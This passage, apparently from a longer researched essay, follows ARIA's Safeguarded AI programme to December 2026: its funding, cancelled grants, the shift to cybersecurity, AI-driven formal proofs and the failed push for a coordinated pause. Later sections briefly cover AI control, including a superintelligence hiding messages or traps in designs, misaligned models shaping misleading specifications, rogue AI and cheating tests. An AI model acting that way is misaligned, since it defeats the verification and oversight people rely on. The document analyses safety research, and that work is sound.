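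In the comments, one reader guessed that ARIA was skipping the toy *Super Mario* world and going straight to cyber-physical systems (computer-controlled machines and infrastructure). The reader later added that a new ARIA funding call mentioned a gatekeeper in a video game, so a toy demonstration was still possible, but an applicant would have to build it.

The programme did gather people quickly. ARIA had expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, and its *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 projects, with leaders at universities including Oxford, Edinburgh, Pisa and Tallinn. Vanessa Kosoy leads one of the projects. Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham studies certificates for systems that behave randomly, and Stefano Gogioso's aims to speed up the calculations for verifying neural networks. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports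 that Oxford researchers lead two of the nine applications teams.

The six sociotechnical teams took up questions that OAA had left to its bargaining procedure. According to ARIA, Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is studying how to combine different people's preferences about safety, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI is working on AI that follows the law. Theory, applications and sociotechnical work together total 37 projects, many times more than the handful of internships Kolly and Segerie had proposed as a start.

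The results were much more limited. The theory teams were meant to produce one dissertation-length definition of the modelling language and its companion languages. In July 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview with davidad, still listed the main theory document as due that September. ARIA's November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, reports no finished world model, verified controller or demonstration of the full method. Davidad was then still deciding what the platform's first convincing example should be.

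The order of the work explains much of this. Theory came first because the platform depended on it. Davidad had moved work on applications earlier after readers of the first version of the thesis asked for more attention to practical needs, but the first phase covered only collecting requirements and data and drafting models by hand. ARIA chose the platform teams only after April 2025, for projects of 27 to 30 months, and the first decision on whether they would continue was not due until 2026. ARIA had also paid teams to write proposals for the machine learning work, but it stopped the selection before awarding the £18 million, so the programme's main experiment on whether verified AI could compete never began.

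The sceptical reviewer of the 2023 article had wanted the prototypes first. A crude gatekeeper for a toy grid in 2024 would have proved little about safety, but it could have provided a first measurement of how much the checks reduce performance and how long people take to review a model. Without that measurement, the 2023 estimates remained guesses. By autumn 2025 such experiments were two years behind the roadmap, even though the shortage of money that might have excused the delay had ended in 2024.

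### What ARIA could not buy

Government backing gave the plan legitimacy that a forum post could not, and Bengio's appointment helped build the reputation that the roadmap called for. None of this committed any frontier lab to stop, or even to invest. The thesis offers joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information-sharing arrangements, mostly with partner agencies and researchers in other countries. These might help form a coalition, but they fall far short of the formal agreement among labs that the roadmap required.

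Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would change what governments and companies believed was possible, and that they would then reach an agreement. The open-source platform could help by letting rivals check each other's safety certificates. However, labs have to accept the restrictions before their certificates are useful, and the evidence meant to persuade them was due at the end of the programme.

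The thesis also required a longer wait than the halt of at least a year that Kolly and Segerie had expected. In davidad's game, the players restrict superhuman AI to safeguarded systems for 10 years in the best case, and cooperation remains rational only if the restriction lasts no more than about 14. They could earn something from those systems in the meantime, which makes the restriction easier to accept than a complete halt of the same length. But if it began when the programme's tools were ready, at the end of 2027, it would last until the end of 2037 in the best case. By July 2026, according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's interview, davidad had given up on the world coordinating to make everyone use AI safely.

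## How frontier AI outpaced the programme (November 2025 to December 2026)

By autumn 2025 davidad thought he would probably reject every team competing for the £18 million machine-learning grant (old TA2). He expected that general-purpose frontier models could soon do much of what the grant was meant to pay for. He told ARIA in its November interview that each of the last four or five frontier models had exceeded his expectations, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA cancelled the whole area.

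If davidad was right, ARIA could get these abilities for the price of using commercial models. But better general models don't replace the planned contest between a verified controller and uncertified alternatives.

ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling (TA1), which covers the theory, the software platform and its interfaces. Davidad wanted the tools to work for software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well as for physical machinery. He also expected frontier labs to use them as training exercises, because a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests. This would give the labs a reason to use the programme's work even without an agreement among themselves.

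Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applications (old TA3), on physical systems such as power grids, but let the first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. ARIA explained that AI had advanced faster than it projected, and that this disproved one of its hypotheses, that developers might keep high-risk dual-use AI (capable of both useful and harmful work) from becoming openly available. ARIA had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. If anyone can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere, the safer service protects only against misuse by the customers who choose it.

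That spring davidad became the programme's technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, took over as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that ARIA usually appoints directors for three years and that davidad had served almost that long. The handover is therefore not in itself a sign of trouble. ARIA still listed Ammann as director in October 2026, but its latest team list includes davidad as technical adviser and no director, without explanation, so it is unclear who leads the programme now.

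In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann also conceded that timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become "less likely". The programme would instead help society withstand dangerous AI, starting with cybersecurity. Applications became the new TA2, and the programme was still due to finish at the end of 2027.

ARIA offered £20 million for cybersecurity projects in May and eventually committed £22 million to eight of them. They range from software to contain AI agents to protection for the code on millions of Android devices. Adding the £18 million for tooling and the earlier budgets for theory, platform, sociotechnical work and first-phase applications would bring the total to £66.5 million, more than the whole programme's budget. Some of these sums must overlap, or ARIA must have spent less than it planned.

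### Davidad's view of the original plan

In his July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, davidad recalled predicting in 2022 that OAA would take 5 to 10 years. Connor Leahy, another AI safety researcher, had expected 30 to 60. Davidad's estimate meant OAA would be ready between 2027 and 2032, which he now considers too late. For the plan to prevent someone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence, he said, "it would need to have been ready now". Davidad thus concedes much of the objection about time, though he still thinks the plan is technically feasible.

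He gave up on international coordination mainly because of a Chinese project to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Reuters reported the project in late 2025. Even if it fails, China's leaders have reason to think it might succeed, which davidad believes makes an agreement to slow down unworkable. The project also weakens his 2023 proposal for a global limit on training compute, which depended on governments being able to control the hardware.

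His other reason is that people now think AI is less dangerous. He said coordination would be easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but some companies and governments would now rather race than have everyone slow down. The game in his 2024 thesis supports this. If a lab put the risk of an accident on the mainstream route at 5% and thought the safe route had no risk, it would cooperate only if it kept more than 95% of AI's total value. Even if 20% of that value were available during the restrictions, the lab would cooperate only if the restrictions ended within about 15 months.

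Davidad's estimate of the risk has fallen to about that level. In January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. By July his overall estimate of doom was below 5%. He came to think frontier models were much better aligned than he had expected, so he considers the original plan less necessary as well as too late.

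Other researchers are less reassured. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, told Transformer that alignment is still "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expects many current methods to break down once models are superhuman. If Leike and Greenblatt are right, people may still need a way to use AI systems they can't trust, and the plan's lateness is a serious loss.

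Davidad now expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be aligned. He wants the aligned ones to use the programme's tools to prove things to each other, so that they can cooperate against the rogue ones. This plan doesn't require every lab to stop, but it does require many trustworthy AI systems, which OAA was designed not to need.

### How much cheaper proofs have become

Before AI could help, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to ARIA's cybersecurity call. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because effort has tended to grow faster than system size. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

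AI has made ordinary programming much faster, which makes this gap more obvious. Ammann cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Epoch AI estimated the job would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Verifying that many lines at seL4's rate would take about 46 person-years.

Bursuc and colleagues measured how well AI can write verified code in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). They collected 12,504 formal specifications in three languages designed for verification. For each one, an off-the-shelf language model had to write a program and enough of a proof for an automatic checker to confirm that the program met the specification. ARIA reports these results:

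| Language | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% |
| Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust | 44% |
| Lean | 27% |

The differences probably reflect how much of the proof the AI has to write. Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers to fill in many of the steps, whereas in Lean the AI usually has to write more of them itself. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores understate what AI can do now. But the tasks came with finished specifications, so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard it is to write one.

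In early 2026 the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, used a general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a compression library found on nearly every computer, into Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original (Ammann, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, SoTA Letters). The AI had no special training in proving theorems, which supports davidad's reason for cancelling the machine-learning grant. In September and October 2026 OpenAI published machine-checked AI proofs that settled the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026) and the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

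These results make it hard to argue that finding proofs will remain the main obstacle. ARIA's cybersecurity projects should show how far this carries over to software that people rely on. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component. Independent attackers who have watched the work then spend a week trying to break it, and the team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. A typical team has two to four people. Even four people do less than half a person-year of work in six weeks, so to verify something the size of seL4 in one cycle, they would have to be nearly 60 times as productive per person as its original team.

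Part of the cost will move from people to computing. ARIA expects teams to budget an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. Eight cycles fit between the planned start on 1 September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost up to £1.6 million, about half of a typical project's £2.5–3.5 million. The first cycle should have ended in late October, but ARIA has not yet published results on its programme page.

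### What remains expensive

A proof shows only that a system meets its specification. The zlib theorem is short and easy to understand, but by itself it doesn't cover decompressing a corrupt or malicious file. Someone has to notice that omission and decide what the program should do. If proofs take 80 person-years of a 100-person-year project, making them 100 times faster reduces the total to about 21, and no further improvement in proving can bring it below 20.

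Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions more. Part of the tooling money therefore goes to interfaces that help people find hidden assumptions, unusual cases and counterexamples. She also leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A checker can reject a false proof from a misaligned model, but it can't detect a misleading specification that the model helped to write.

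Even for software, some of the necessary specifications don't exist. Chip designers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and engineers discover the ambiguities when two chips behave differently. Researchers are still working out how to describe the order in which some processors read and write memory. The projects also exclude attacks through phishing, compromised suppliers, bad configuration and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks they do cover, which rely only on software flaws, account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

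Cybersecurity is still easier to specify than most of what OAA had to cover. An attacker on a network can only send data to a program, so the builders can in principle describe every possible input and prove that none causes forbidden behaviour, without having to model the weather, an epidemic or the public's reactions. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI has made proofs affordable, but it would be little evidence of what a world model would cost.

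The first-phase applications give some idea of what a world model involves. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes they described. AI could speed up the interviews and the modelling, but the team still had to find out how the industry works and which problems matter to it.

Davidad remains optimistic about larger models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that good scientific theories are usually simple, even though the best engineering designs and the proofs about them may be too complex for anyone to follow. People would have to understand only the underlying assumptions. He also said that a world model could help to prove, for example, that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, without having to simulate the future. This would avoid some of the computing that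 Kolly and Segerie expected when they wrote that the simulation must be fast enough to train a policy on.

However, he thought that checking the scientific assumptions would take "many thousands or hundreds of thousands" of scientists, with AI to help them. If 10,000 scientists spent a year on it, that would be more than three times the 2,900 person-years calculated for a million lines of code. This comparison is too rough to serve as a budget, but it suggests that davidad still expects human review to be an enormous job after AI has made proofs easy to produce.

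Davidad also thinks the specifications would limit what people could safely ask a superintelligent AI to do. To stop the AI from hiding a message or a trap in a design, they would have to specify the problem so tightly that it had only one correct answer. For a protective mask, they might have to rank 50 criteria, including ones they don't care about, such as how smooth the surface is. He estimates that tasks producing 5–12% of GDP could have specifications like this. He concedes that unrestricted AI could do far more, so the loss of performance would be large even if proofs were free.

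### Whether the helpers have arrived

The plan relied on near-AGI models that were useful but not yet dangerous. By December 2026 AI systems are capable enough to do the plan's coding and proof-finding. They can write large programs and solve famous mathematical problems with proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has yet shown that they can turn the science of a whole field into a formal model that experts accept, partly because the programme hasn't finished the language for writing such models.

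The models are less clearly safe. ARIA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. The same skills help people repair software, but the dangerous cybersecurity abilities arrived at the same time as the useful ones. The builders therefore can't count on a long period in which AI is useful to them and harmless to everyone else, though this doesn't show that the models could cause an existential catastrophe.

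The formal tools are developing more slowly than the AI. Davidad said in July that there was nothing yet for people to try, and that the first useful tools for world modelling should be ready at the end of 2027. Programmers had only begun to write Kolm, a database in which very large numbers of AI agents could work on the same proof. The original roadmap had scheduled the first experiments with the modelling language for 2023.

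### How long anyone has stopped

The closest thing in 2026 to the joint, year-long halt that Kolly and Segerie had thought necessary was a delay at one company, Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued.

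The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. If the effect grew in proportion, which is a rough assumption, a similar delay lasting a year would gain 17 to 26 days. A lab that stops alone therefore gives the builders very little time. Amodei's decision does show that a leading company will accept some delay for safety, which makes a joint halt slightly easier to imagine.

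The main joint commitment of the year was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The agreement could help build trust among the labs, but it doesn't require anyone to stop training or invest in verification. It also lacks the United States and China, whose cooperation a global limit on compute would need most.

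Davidad still thinks the United States and China could agree to restrict the most capable models to vetted organisations. They might accept this because both could keep racing to develop AI. The restriction would make misuse harder, but because development would continue, it would give no extra time to build the Open Agency Architecture.

Even the year-long halt might no longer be enough. If every major lab had stopped in December 2026, the halt would end in December 2027, just as the programme's first useful tools were due and before anyone had used them to build a large world model.
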